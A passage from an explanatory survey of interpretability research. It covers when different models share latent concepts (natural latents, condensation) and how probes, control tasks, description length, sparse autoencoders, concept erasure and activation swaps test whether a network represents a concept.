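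To see whether this happens in practice, Nielsen and colleagues trained networks with a two-dimensional last layer on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Trucks and automobiles were consistently neighbours, but other neighbours changed from one training run to the next. Trucks lay between automobiles and ships in one network, and between automobiles and horses in another. The two networks performed almost equally well on test images, with log scores of −1.19 and −1.18, but the linear similarity of their last layers was only 0.55.

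However, the divergence between these networks was about 1.1, almost as large as their losses, so they did not predict alike. The experiment shows that equal log scores don't guarantee similar representations. It doesn't show whether ordinary training ever produces two networks with nearly identical predictions and very different last layers. The two-dimensional layer may also exaggerate the problem, because each class can have only two neighbours.

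Two networks do have similar last layers if their predictions agree in a stricter sense. Nielsen and colleagues define a distance that compares the logarithms of the probabilities, so that unlikely outputs count as much as likely ones. For each output, they rescale each network's log probabilities by how much its log odds vary, take the difference between the two networks, and measure how much that difference varies across inputs. They do the same across outputs for each input. The distance is essentially the largest of these figures. If it is at most ε, the dissimilarity between the last layers, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 2Mε. For the shuffled networks, this distance stayed at about 1.32 while the divergence approached zero.

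The bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M), where M is the number of dimensions in the last layer. That limit is 0.25 for two dimensions and 0.0005 for a thousand. The two CIFAR-10 networks were about 1.55 apart. A legible model and a better model will usually disagree too much for the bound to be informative, and many legible models have no comparable last layer.

Nielsen and colleagues also found that as networks got wider, the average distance between their predictions fell and their last layers became more similar. They trained networks to classify points on a plane by direction, with twenty runs at each of five widths from 16 to 256 units, and kept the networks that were more than 90% accurate. The task was tiny and artificial, so this is only a hint about what larger networks do with real data.

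### Two compressions of one dataset

Wentworth expects good models of the same data to be related in a simple way. In an online discussion of Egan's law, he asked for a theorem showing that if someone finds a pattern in data that is unlikely to be due to chance, any other model of the data either has a property that corresponds to the pattern or is wrong or incomplete. Merely predicting the pattern would not count as having such a property.

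A commenter doubted that such a theorem exists. Suppose classical mechanics explains some data very well in terms of point particles. The commenter thought a later model might have no simple relation to those particles. To find them, one might have to reproduce the data from the later model and then infer the particles from the data again.

Wentworth claimed the opposite. If one model compresses a terabyte of data to a gigabyte and another compresses it to 500 megabytes, he thought it should be possible to state how the two are related without decompressing the data. Otherwise, he argued, the models must have captured different patterns, and a third model that captured both sets of patterns should compress the data better than either. The commenter replied that precise versions of this claim tended to be false, with easy counterexamples when the rougher model is already very simple. Wentworth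 blamed the formalism for treating models as arbitrary computer programs, but admitted he was still unsure what the relation should be.

The maximum-entropy theorem supports the claim about a third model, at least for constraints on averages. But some pairs of models neither share a concept nor improve when combined. The two forecasters' models capture the same pattern, so combining them would gain nothing, yet neither model contains the other forecaster's variable. A theorem guaranteeing a shared concept therefore needs some condition on the concept itself.

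### Wentworth's first correspondence theorem

Wentworth proved a theorem with such a condition in 2020. Suppose two quantities, X1 and X2, are related, and we have enough data to know exactly how often each pair of values occurs. A model explains the relation if X1 and X2 are independent given the value of the model's latent variable. Wentworth asked when there is a single latent variable that can be worked out from each such model's latent variable.

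Suppose the widget company sells only to businesses on weekdays and only to households at weekends. On weekdays it sells 30 or 40 widgets in the morning and 50 or 60 in the afternoon. At weekends it sells one or two in the morning and three or four in the afternoon. Once the type of day is known, the morning figure does not help predict the afternoon figure. In a table with a row for each morning figure and a column for each afternoon figure, the non-zero probabilities would form two separate blocks.

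Every model that explains how mornings relate to afternoons must then contain enough information to determine whether the block is weekday or weekend, even if the model was never given the day of the week. Suppose some value of a model's latent variable were compatible with both blocks. Mornings and afternoons are independent given that value, so there would be some chance of a weekday morning followed by a weekend afternoon. That never happens, so no such value can exist.

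Wentworth also proved that the guarantee holds only in cases like this, where X1 and X2 vary independently except for a deterministic constraint. Here, the constraint is that the morning and the afternoon always belong to the same type of day. In the rainy town, all four combinations of wet and dry occur, so there are no separate blocks and the forecasters need not share anything.

Wentworth pointed out that the theorem can be applied to parts of X1 and X2, which makes its condition less restrictive than it seems. It's enough that something calculated from X1 always equals something calculated from X2. Many laws of physics supply constraints of this kind. For instance, two separate sets of measurements should give the same value for the gravitational constant, so Wentworth expects any future theory that matches the measurements to contain something that corresponds to the constant. Real measurements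 agree only approximately, and in 2020 he assumed without proof that the theorem would extend to that case.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell gave a version with approximations in 2025. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about X1 and X2. Each has a latent variable that satisfies mediation, which means that X1 and X2 are independent given the latent. Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent Bob has, if and only if hers also satisfies redundancy, which means that it can be determined from X1 alone and also from X2 alone. A latent that satisfies both conditions is called a natural latent.

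Temperature in a gas at equilibrium is a good example. It is redundant because it can be estimated precisely from any moderately sized region of the gas. It also mediates because, given the temperature, the exact state of the molecules in one region reveals almost nothing about those in a distant region.

The proof that the two conditions are sufficient is similar to the argument about weekdays. Once we know the value of Bob's latent, X1 and X2 are independent. Alice's latent is a function of X1 alone and also a function of X2 alone. A quantity that can be computed from either of two independent variables can take only one value, so Alice's latent is fixed once we know Bob's.

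Redundancy is necessary because Bob could choose X1 itself as his latent. This choice satisfies mediation, since someone who already knows X1 can learn nothing more about it from X2. If Alice's latent is a function of Bob's even in this case, it must be a function of X1. Bob could also choose X2, so Alice's latent must be a function of X2 as well. The wet spells in the rain example mediate between the two days but are not redundant, because a single wet day is not enough to tell whether a wet spell is under way.

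Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the approximate version with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which is the face that came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The majority face is almost redundant, because it is nearly always the same in both batches. Seeing the second batch reduces the uncertainty about the first batch's majority face from one bit to 0.058 bits on average. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from coins that are nearly fair.

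The theorem's bound is the mediation error, which is zero here, plus twice the redundancy error. Knowing the bias therefore leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority face. Wentworth and Lorell leave it as an exercise to reduce this bound to 0.058. This follows because, given the bias, the second batch provides no further information about the first. The uncertainty given the bias is therefore the same as the uncertainty given both the bias and the second batch, which can't be more than the uncertainty given the second batch alone. The true figure, calculated directly, is about 0.04 bits.

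The majority face is redundant, but it is not a natural latent because it does not mediate between the batches. If 900 of the first 1,000 flips are heads, about 900 of the next 1,000 probably will be too, but someone who knows only that most flips were heads cannot predict that. The bias, rounded to some number of decimal places, is a better candidate. Finer rounding makes the rounded bias harder to determine from a single batch, while coarser rounding leaves more of the connection between the batches unexplained. A concept can come close to satisfying both conditions only if some level of detail keeps both errors small.

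Whether a natural latent exists also depends on how the data is divided. A single roll of a die gives little information about the die's bias, and Wentworth and Lorell's error bound gets worse as the number of parts increases. They therefore recommend treating 1,000 rolls as two batches of 500. Some data has no natural latent under any division.

### Condensation: agreement on many concepts

A natural latent is one variable that all the chosen parts of the data have in common. But people use many concepts at once, and each concerns only some things. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, proposed in 2025, addresses this case. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains the theory by imagining an information desk whose clerks look up answers in notebooks.

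Each notebook is tagged with the questions it is relevant to. Visitors may ask several questions at once, and the clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of them. The aim is to minimize the total amount of text the clerk fetches. Suppose that answers about fluid mechanics and population dynamics both rely on differential equations. If both notebooks explain differential equations, the clerk must fetch the same material twice for a visitor who asks about both subjects. Putting that material in a separate notebook with both tags reduces the total.

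In the mathematical version, the answers are the observed variables, the notebooks are latent variables, and entropy replaces length. For a set of observed variables S, the score is

score(S) = Σ H(notebook | notebooks with all of its tags and more),

where the sum runs over all notebooks relevant to anything in S, and H(A | B) is the uncertainty that remains about A when one knows B. The score uses this conditional entropy because the clerk always fetches the more general notebooks along with the specialized one. The score can't be lower than the joint entropy of the variables in S, which is the least information that could reproduce them. If it reaches this minimum for every set S, the notebooks are a perfect condensation.

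Suppose the widget company has three shops. Each shop's daily report contains one bit about the weather, which is the same for all three, and one bit about whether that shop made a profit, which is independent of everything else. Two reports together contain three bits of information. If each report has its own notebook, the clerk fetches four bits to answer a question about two shops, because the weather is fetched twice. If the weather has a separate notebook tagged for all three shops, the same question takes three bits, and every other question also takes the minimum number of bits.

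The score can distinguish between models that the log score cannot. For example, 36 points on a plane might form four clusters, arranged as two groups of two. The clusters within a group are near each other, and all four have the same shape, either round or stretched along one of the diagonals. One model might generate the points one by one, each based on all the points before it. Another might turn a single large random vector into all 36 points at once. A third might sample the shape first, then a centre for each group, then a centre for each cluster, and finally the points.

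All three models can assign identical probabilities to every arrangement of points, which makes their log scores identical. But in the first model, the answer to a question about the last few points depends on nearly all the earlier ones, and in the second, every answer depends on the entire vector. Both have poor scores for most small sets of points. The third model comes much closer to the minimum and is also the one whose latent variables a person would recognise.

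Two of Eisenstat's theorems concern when analysts will agree. One of them, Theorem 5.15, covers two perfect condensations of the same data. For any set of observed variables, each condensation has a collection of latents that are relevant to every variable in the set, and possibly to others. Either collection determines the other. In the clustering example, two analysts with perfect condensations would therefore agree about the combination of a cluster's centre, its group's centre and the common shape, though they might divide this information among their latents differently. A natural latent is a special case in which only one latent is relevant to more than one part of the data.

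Theorem 6.8 covers imperfect condensations, where information may have leaked from one latent into its neighbours. It limits the uncertainty that remains about one analyst's latents given a collection of the other's, which may be slightly larger than the exact counterpart. *Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026), a survey of open problems, describes what should follow when the condensations are almost perfect. Each latent in one model should match one latent in the other if the latents concern clearly different sets of observations. Otherwise, a small set of latents in one model should still determine each latent in the other. Eisenstat believes he can prove theorems of this kind, but he gives only an informal account and says the theory needs less artificial examples.

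He illustrates the looser kind of match with a random walk, in which a walker steps left or right at random. One analyst describes the walk by the walker's position halfway through, then at a point within each half, and so on down to single steps. Another analyst does the same but chooses slightly different points. The walker's position at step 500 does not determine the position at step 520, so the two analysts' positions do not match one to one. But each of one analyst's positions can be nearly determined from a few of the other's. If human concepts relate to a network's internal features in this way, a search for one feature per concept could fail even though the concepts are recoverable from combinations of features.

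Some data have no good condensation. Suppose two people each flip a fair coin, and a third person writes down whether the results match. Any two of these three facts are independent, so they have no common information to put in a shared notebook. Three separate notebooks contain three bits, one more than necessary, because any two of the facts determine the third. Demski also considers the rules of the information desk artificial. The theorems require visitors to ask several questions at once and clerks to fetch every notebook with a matching tag, and he finds these assumptions hard to justify except by the results they make possible.

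### When the better model predicts differently

Natural latents and condensation both start from models that agree about the data, but a better model by definition makes different predictions from the legible one. However, in Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, Alice and Bob need to agree only about X1 and X2, which can be a small part of everything they predict. For example, an old theory of gases and a new one may make different predictions at extreme pressures but predict the same readings for two thermometers in the same room. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use this to choose concepts that will carry over to future theories, provided that the new theory's latents explain all the interactions between the chosen parts.

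The half of the argument that matters most here does not require the legible model. To show that a latent in the better model determines a human concept, we only need to know that the latent mediates between X1 and X2, and that under the better model's predictions, one can read the concept from either part.

The previous section's argument can help with the second requirement, because whether two judgments agree is itself a data feature with a true average. Suppose people judge whether some yes-or-no concept applies, first from X1 and then from X2, and the two judgments agree 99% of the time. Suppose also that adding this as a constraint would raise the better model's log score by no more than 0.0002. Then the model must give agreement a probability of at least 98%, so X2 leaves at most 0.14 bits of uncertainty about the judgment from X1. By the same proof as for the coin, any latent that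 mediates between X1 and X2 also leaves at most 0.14 bits of uncertainty about that judgment. If the latent mediates only approximately, the bound grows by the mediation error. Disagreements between the two models about anything else don't affect the result.

A small Kullback–Leibler divergence matters little here, although it was enough to invalidate the result about last layers. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if a distribution satisfies an independence condition exactly, any distribution within a divergence of ε from it satisfies the condition to within ε. The results differ because a linear relation between last layers depends on the probabilities of even the least likely outputs, whereas a latent can leave little uncertainty about a concept on average and still get some rare cases wrong.

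The first requirement, that the better model has a latent that mediates, is easy to meet in an unhelpful way. When a network predicts the second half of a text from the first, everything in the first half that affects the prediction has to pass through the network's activations, so the activations mediate between the two halves. But they may also contain a complete copy of the first half, which would be like Bob's choice of X1 as his latent.

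A chess player can usually tell whether White's king is exposed by looking at the position either before or after a quiet move. Any model that explains how the two positions are related must therefore contain something that determines whether the king is exposed. But the board itself determines this, so a network could satisfy the theorem by passing the board along unchanged.

The theorem is more informative about a network that has to compress its input. Wentworth and Lorell prove that a natural latent is the smallest mediator, meaning that every other mediator determines it. They therefore expect systems with limited bandwidth between their observations and their predictions to represent natural latents. This expectation is an intuition rather than a theorem, because a compressed state can still mix the natural latent with other information. Still, it suggests that the narrowest part of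 a network is a good place to look for human concepts.

### Functions that are hard to compute

Even when a guarantee applies, it may establish only that a function from one model's latents to the other's exists, not that the function is practical to compute. Suppose Alice's latent is a pair of large prime numbers and Bob's is their product. Each determines the other, so the conditional entropy is zero in both directions. Alice can compute Bob's latent with one multiplication, but Bob has to factor his to recover hers, and nobody knows how to do that in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer when the primes have several hundred digits. Entropy does not reflect this difference. Neither does condensation, which, as Demski notes, accounts for the effort of retrieving information but not of computing with it.

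A network could therefore satisfy these theorems even if no simple probe could find the concept. In Baker and colleagues' terms, the network would contain information about the concept, but that information might not be usable. The theorem about last layers does guarantee a simple, linear translation, but only between networks of the same type that agree almost perfectly, even about unlikely outputs. The theorems about natural latents and condensation tolerate more disagreement, but don't limit how complicated the translation can be. None of these theorems can show that a network uses a concept, because they don't cover what happens when someone changes the activations.

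A translation between two models' concepts also doesn't show which human word matches which concept. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that two agents who want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to natural latents, and over which parts of the world. Finding "exposed king" in a chess network, for example, still takes labelled positions and a probe.

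## How can one test whether a network represents a concept?

The usual way to look for a known concept in a network is to train a linear probe. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the method to study what individual layers do, and found that classes become easier to separate linearly with each layer. But a probe can be accurate for reasons unrelated to what the network learned, so much of the later work on probes concerns controls for this. To find out whether a network uses a concept, researchers have to change the network's activations.

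### Training a linear probe

McGrath and colleagues followed a typical procedure when they searched AlphaZero for chess concepts.

1. Label the inputs. They drew 100,000 games at random from the ChessBase archive, removed duplicate positions, and calculated each concept for each position. For king safety, they used the score from Stockfish's own king-safety function.
2. Record the activations. They ran the network on each position and saved the 16,384 numbers at the end of each of its 20 layers.
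3. Fit the probe. For one concept and one layer, they looked for the weights w and the constant b that minimize

   average of (w·a + b − c)² + λ(Σ|wᵢ| + |b|),

   where a is the list of activations and c is the concept's value. The penalty, whose strength is λ, pushes most of the weights to zero, so the probe relies on few activations. (For yes-or-no concepts, a further function squeezes w·a + b into the range from 0 to 1.)
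4. Test the probe on new positions. They trained on up to 100,000 positions, chose λ on another 30,000, and measured accuracy on 30,000 more.
5. Train the same probe on something that should not contain the concept in a convenient form, and compare.

A probe trained on one of the network's layers can be compared with the same probe trained on the raw input. AlphaZero's input marks where each type of piece stands, so a weighted sum of the input gives the material on the board. A probe that finds material in the tenth layer therefore reveals nothing about what the network has computed. King safety is a better test because it depends on where the attackers stand relative to the king, which a weighted sum of the raw input can't capture well.

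An untrained network is another useful comparison, because even random layers can make a concept easier to read. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured this effect in the language model ELMo. Their probe predicted a word's part of speech with 91.3% accuracy from ELMo's embeddings, which encode each word without its context, and 97.8% accuracy from the layer above. When they replaced all the weights above the embeddings with random ones, accuracy from that layer was still 95.7%, so about two-thirds of the improvement required no training of those layers.

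### Why high accuracy can mean little

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) proved that, as measured by mutual information, a network's activations never contain more about a concept than its input does, and usually contain exactly as much. Let T be a label, such as a word's part of speech, S the sentence, and R the network's activations on that sentence. The mutual information I(T; S) is the amount by which knowing S reduces the uncertainty about T. The network computes R from S, and processing cannot add information, so I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S). But if no two sentences produce exactly the same activations, one can in principle recover S from R. That recovery is also processing, so I(T; S) ≤ I(T; R), and the two quantities are equal.

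The same argument applies to chess, because McGrath and colleagues define a concept as a function of the network's input. If every position has its own pattern of activations, a strong enough probe can decode king safety from any layer, even in an untrained network.

Pimentel and colleagues conclude that there is no difference between a probe that reads a concept from the activations and one that learns to compute the concept on its own. They recommend using the most accurate probe available, however complex, but accept that a perfect probe would reveal facts about language, not about the network.

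Pimentel and colleagues' own experiments suggest that this account is incomplete. They trained probes on BERT, another language model, in eleven languages, and compared them with probes on simple word vectors that ignore context. For grammatical relations between words, BERT provided at most 12% more information than the word vectors. For parts of speech, it appeared to provide slightly less in six of the eleven languages. In theory, BERT can't provide less information than the word vectors, because its activations determine which word they belong to. But the probes could not learn to extract all of that information from a limited amount of data. Pimentel and colleagues suggest that researchers should study how easy information is to extract, but they leave it to others to define ease of extraction.

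### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, had already proposed a way to detect probes that do too much of the work. For English parts of speech, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which the word kept in every sentence. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by memorizing which tag belongs to which word. They then defined

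selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe on ELMo's first layer scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe was almost no better on the real tags, but it could have learned nearly any labelling of the vocabulary. Cutting its hidden layer to ten units raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy on the real tags by only a tenth of a percentage point.

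Pimentel and colleagues object that selectivity penalizes memorization, even though people also have to memorize a great deal to learn a language. Selectivity also depends on the representation being probed. Hewitt and Liang found that the linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first but more selective (31.4), perhaps because the identity of each word is easier to read in the first layer. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a sharper conflict between selectivity and other tests. Its method scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but the study's other tests indicated the opposite. High selectivity rules out only the shortcut that the control task was designed to detect, so *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, seems to go too far in taking it as a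 sign that the network genuinely encodes the property.

Researchers therefore need a control for the specific shortcut they are worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a language model's step-by-step reasoning would lead to success when copied into another run. Activations from early steps succeed more often than those from late steps, so a probe could do well by detecting only how early the step came. One of the study's controls shuffles the real labels among activations from the same step. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by averages of 0.284 and 0.263 in the two models, on a scale where random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

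A chess researcher could do the same to rule out castling as a shortcut. She would shuffle the "exposed" labels among positions where White has castled, and separately among those where White has not. A probe that detects only castling would score equally well on the real and the shuffled labels.

### Description length

Accuracy also doesn't measure how much data or how large a probe was needed to reach it. To account for this, Voita and Titov imagine that Alice has to send Bob a list of labels in as few bits as possible. Both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels. If they share a probe that gives the correct label a probability of p, Alice can send that label in −log₂ p bits, but Bob has no probe at the start.

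In one version, called the online code, Alice sends a first block of t₁ labels without a probe. This costs log₂ K bits per label, where K is the number of possible labels. She and Bob each train the same probe on this block, and she uses it to encode the next block. They then retrain on everything sent so far and repeat the process until Bob has all the labels. The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1),

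where pᵢ(block i + 1) is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the labels in the next one.

Suppose Alice is sending the labels for 1,000 chess positions, each either "exposed" or "safe". If 100 labels are enough to train a probe that gives each correct answer a probability of 90%, she needs 100 bits for those labels and 900 × 0.152 = 137 bits for the rest, or 237 in total. If the probe needs 500 labels to become that good, the total is 576 bits. Both probes end up equally accurate, but the shorter code shows that the activations in the first case have a much clearer connection to the concept.

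Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with this measure. On ELMo's embeddings, a probe with two hidden layers was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the description length was shorter for the real tags (173 kilobits) than for the random ones (302). Without a probe, either set would take about 5,100 kilobits. Across ten probe designs, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight, while description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Description length also separated the trained ELMo from the version with random weights more clearly than accuracy did. Their first layers differed by only about two percentage points in accuracy, but the description lengths were 192 kilobits for the trained network and 294 for the random one.

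A second version of the measure directly penalizes the probe's weights and removes units whose benefit doesn't outweigh their penalty. The probes began with 1,000 units in each hidden layer. Those for the real tags kept between 33 and 75, while those for the random tags kept between 137 and 481.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, put a limit on the readout into the definition of information itself. One first chooses a family V of permitted readouts, such as all linear probes. H_V(Y) is the lowest average of −log p that any readout in V can achieve when it predicts the concept Y without seeing the activations X, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest it can achieve when it does see them. The usable information is

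I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

The average of −log p is the negative of the log score, so usable information is how much the activations improve the log score of the best permitted readout of the concept.

If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information, and Pimentel and colleagues' theorem applies. If V is restricted, processing can create usable information. Suppose two days are each wet with probability 0.5, independently, and the concept is "same weather on both days". The two days' weather determines the answer, so it contains one bit of information about the concept. But a linear readout can do no better than guess, because neither day's weather alone makes either answer more likely, and a weighted sum of the two doesn't help. If a network computes one more number, which is 1 when both days are wet and 0 otherwise, a linear readout of all three can get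 the answer right every time, so the usable information rises from zero to one bit.

Usable information also depends on direction because, as Xu and colleagues point out, many functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse. For example, a readout with a realistic time limit can multiply two large primes but can't recover them from their product.

Xu and colleagues tested short videos in which two handwritten digits move according to fixed rules. Every pair of frames has the same mutual information, so mutual information can't show which frames are close together. But when they counted only the information a neural network could extract, nearby frames were more informative about each other than distant ones, and they could recover the order of frames less than nine apart.

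Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, extended the definition to measure what a layer adds to the input. Instead of training one probe on the input and another on the activations, they give the second probe both, and calculate

I_V(activations → concept | input) = H_V(concept | input) − H_V(concept | input, activations).

Giving a probe the word embeddings along with a layer matters when the layer has kept only the difficult part of a concept. For example, a layer might encode a word's part of speech only when the word itself is ambiguous, as "love" is. A probe on that layer alone would do worse than a probe on the embeddings, because most words aren't ambiguous. When the layers of ELMo were probed alone, as is usual, the second seemed to provide less information about part of speech than the first, with a gain over the embeddings of 0.16 bits compared with 0.20.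 When Hewitt and colleagues gave the probe the embeddings as well, the gains were 0.20 bits for the second layer and 0.22 for the first, so half the gap had come from information already in the embeddings.

For a chess network, the equivalent is to measure how much better a linear probe predicts king exposure from the board and activations together than from the board alone. This is probably the best single measure of whether a concept is decodable, but the result always depends on V, the family of probes allowed. Hewitt and colleagues recommend choosing V for reasons outside the theory, and treat the choice as a hypothesis about how the network encodes the concept.

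### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only concepts that someone has thought to label, but a sparse autoencoder searches for internal features without labels. It is based on the idea that a layer may encode far more concepts than it has units, which is possible if only a few concepts apply to any one input.

A researcher records a layer's activations on a very large number of inputs and trains a small network on them. The small network first turns each list of activations a into a much longer list h, and then tries to rebuild a from h:

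h = max(0, Wa + b), â = Dh + d.

Training adjusts W, D, b and d to minimize

‖a − â‖² + λ Σ hᵢ.

The first term penalizes errors in the rebuilt activations, and the second penalizes large values in h, so that most entries are zero for any given input. The columns of D must keep a fixed length, because otherwise training could avoid the penalty by shrinking h and enlarging D. Each entry of h is a candidate internal feature, and the matching column of D is its direction in the activations. The researcher looks at the inputs on which an entry is largest and tries to name what those inputs have in common.

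An autoencoder can lose much of what the network computes. To measure this loss, researchers often replace a with â, let the network finish its calculation, and report what share of its performance survives. That share can be high even when the loss is serious. Suppose a language model has a log score of −2 per token, which falls to −3 with the rebuilt activations and to −13 with the whole layer set to zero. The autoencoder has "recovered" 91% of the difference. But a language model that scores −3 is far weaker than one that scores −2, and the lost information may include the concept one is looking for.

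The method also assumes that one list of features can describe everything in a layer. A chess network might recognise hundreds of specific pawn structures and encode each as a combination of a few dozen general properties, such as open files and weak squares. Some later calculations could use a specific structure, while others use a general property. The activations can be written as a sum of structures or as a sum of properties, but adding both lists together would count everything twice. An autoencoder that finds the structures will make the properties look like a jumble of hundreds of features, and vice versa.

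Squires (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, asks when methods of this type come with a guarantee. He treats concept extraction as identifying the model that generated the data, and reduces the question to finding where two sets overlap. Such guarantees have the same limitation as the theorems about hidden variables in the previous section, because the variables that generated the data may not be the ones people have words for.

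If a researcher already has labels, it is hard to improve on a plain probe. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared probes on autoencoder features with probes on the original activations over many labelled datasets. The probes on autoencoder features did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement. *AxBench* (2025) tested the use of internal features to steer a language model's output towards a chosen concept, and simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders.

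*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) argues that this test underestimated autoencoders. When a supervised procedure was used to select and label their features, autoencoders came close to the benchmark's reference result for LoRA, a method that steers a model by adjusting its weights. The paper also found that high sparsity may not be crucial for good steering. The near-match with LoRA suggests that the autoencoders contained useful features and that the hard part was finding and naming them. However, the procedure needs supervision, which autoencoders were supposed to make unnecessary. For someone who wants to know whether a particular human concept is in a network, these comparisons favour a plain probe. Sparse autoencoders are more promising for finding concepts that nobody thought to label.

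### Erasing a concept

One can test whether a network uses a concept by removing the concept from its activations and checking whether the output changes. LEACE (Belrose et al., 2023) removes everything a linear probe could use to detect the concept, while changing the activations as little as possible.

It relies on the fact that a linear probe can't beat guessing if the average activations are the same with and without the concept. Let μ₁ be the average over exposed-king positions, μ₀ the average over the rest, and μ the average over all positions. Write δ for μ₁ − μ₀. For a yes-or-no concept, the method replaces each a with

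a − δ × w·(a − μ) / (w·δ), where w = Σ⁻¹δ.

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the activations vary together. Almost any other w would also make the two averages equal, but this w does so with the smallest average squared change. If White's king is exposed in 20% of positions, the exposed-king positions move by −0.8δ on average and the others by +0.2δ, so both averages end up at μ.

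The researcher then runs the rest of the network on the altered activations. Suppose White loses 60% of the games with an exposed king and 35% of the others, or 40% overall. If the method erased all the network's information about exposure, and nothing else in the activations is correlated with exposure, the network should now predict about a 40% chance of White losing for both groups.

If the predictions don't change, the network may still use the concept. The activations usually still encode the board, so later layers could work out the king's exposure again. The concept may also survive in a form that a linear probe can't detect. For instance, an activation might be either +2 or −2 when the king is exposed and 0 when it is safe. The average is zero in both cases, so the method changes nothing, but a later layer could recover the concept by squaring the number. Xu and colleagues found this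 type of leak in methods that try to hide a sensitive attribute, such as a person's sex, from machine-learning models. The methods usually hid the attribute from the type of network used to train them, but other types could still extract it.

A change in the predictions is also hard to interpret. It may come from erasing something correlated with exposure, such as whether White has castled. It also shows only that the output depends on whatever the method erased. If the network uses the concept, its output should also change in the right direction when the concept changes.

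### Swapping a concept between inputs

Swapping tests the direction of the effect. One runs the network on two positions, a base and a source, and copies only the concept's value from the source into the base. If the concept lies along a direction u of length one, the new activations are

a_base + u × (u·a_source − u·a_base).

Predicting the effect of a swap requires a legible model. Suppose that model adds a score for material to a score for king safety. In the base position, White is a pawn up and the king is safe, so the total is 1.0 + 0 = 1.0. In the source position, material is equal and White's king is exposed, so the total is 0 − 0.8 = −0.8. With the source's king safety score swapped in, the legible model predicts 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2 for the base position. If the network's evaluation also moves to about 0.2, the direction plays the same role in the network as king safety does in the legible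 model. If the evaluation moves to −0.8, the direction encodes the overall evaluation rather than king safety in particular. If it stays at 1.0, the network isn't using the direction. Repeating this over many pairs gives the share of swaps in which the network's evaluation matches the legible model's prediction.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes an explanation that gives the same outputs as the network from one whose intermediate steps also match the network's activations. A successful activation swap is evidence that a step matches, and comparing ordinary outputs cannot provide that evidence. But the evidence is weaker when the new activations are unlike those any real position would produce, because the network may then behave in ways it never does in play.

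### Can any network match any algorithm?

Swapping doesn't require a concept to lie along a single direction. One could use any reversible map to translate the activations into the legible model's variables plus a remainder, change one variable, and translate back. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, almost any network can be made to match almost any algorithm. In their experiments, flexible maps gave perfect scores even for language models with random weights, which can't do the task.

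This could happen in chess. After a swap, the variables describe a position with the base's details and the source's king safety. Usually no position in the collection fits that description, so the map can translate it into any activations it hasn't yet assigned, including ones that lead to the output the legible model predicts. If it does, the swap succeeds every time because of the map, even if the network is the threat-spotter that never represents king safety.

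Powerful probes raise the same problem, and the natural reply is the same. The researcher must restrict the map before seeing the results, for example to linear maps, and test it on pairs of positions not used to fit it. She should also check that the same kind of map fails on an untrained network. Sutter and colleagues regard the choice of restriction as a dilemma, because there is no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. With too simple a map, the researcher will miss concepts that the network encodes in a complicated way, and with too flexible a map, she will find concepts that aren't there.

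A network's design can partly guide the choice of probe. In the networks that Nielsen and colleagues studied, the last layer affects the output only through weighted sums, so a linear probe is a reasonable choice there. The choice is less clear for earlier layers. Each unit in AlphaZero's next step takes a weighted sum over a three-by-three block of squares, or at most 2,304 activations. A linear probe on the whole layer can combine all 16,384, so it can detect things that no single unit in that step could. The right probe for an early layer may therefore be one that combines fewer activations but can compute nonlinear functions, since several later layers together can compute functions that are far from linear.

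Whether a concept is implied depends only on the network's predictions, so no test on activations can show that it is. The table lists the furthest point on the scale from implied to used that each test can establish for a concept, and why a negative result may be wrong.

| Test | A positive result supports | A negative result may be wrong because |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction over labelled cases | Implied | The sample is small or the labels are poor |
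| Linear probe that beats its controls | Decodable | The network encodes the concept in a non-linear form |
| Sparse autoencoder feature that tracks the labels | Decodable | The autoencoder lost the concept or split it among several features |
| Erasure that changes the predictions | Used, if nothing correlated explains the change | Later layers rebuild the concept or read a non-linear trace |
| Swap that matches the legible model, with a map restricted in advance | Used | The map is too simple, or the network gives the concept a different weight |

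## Which human concepts have been found in networks that beat hand-built models?

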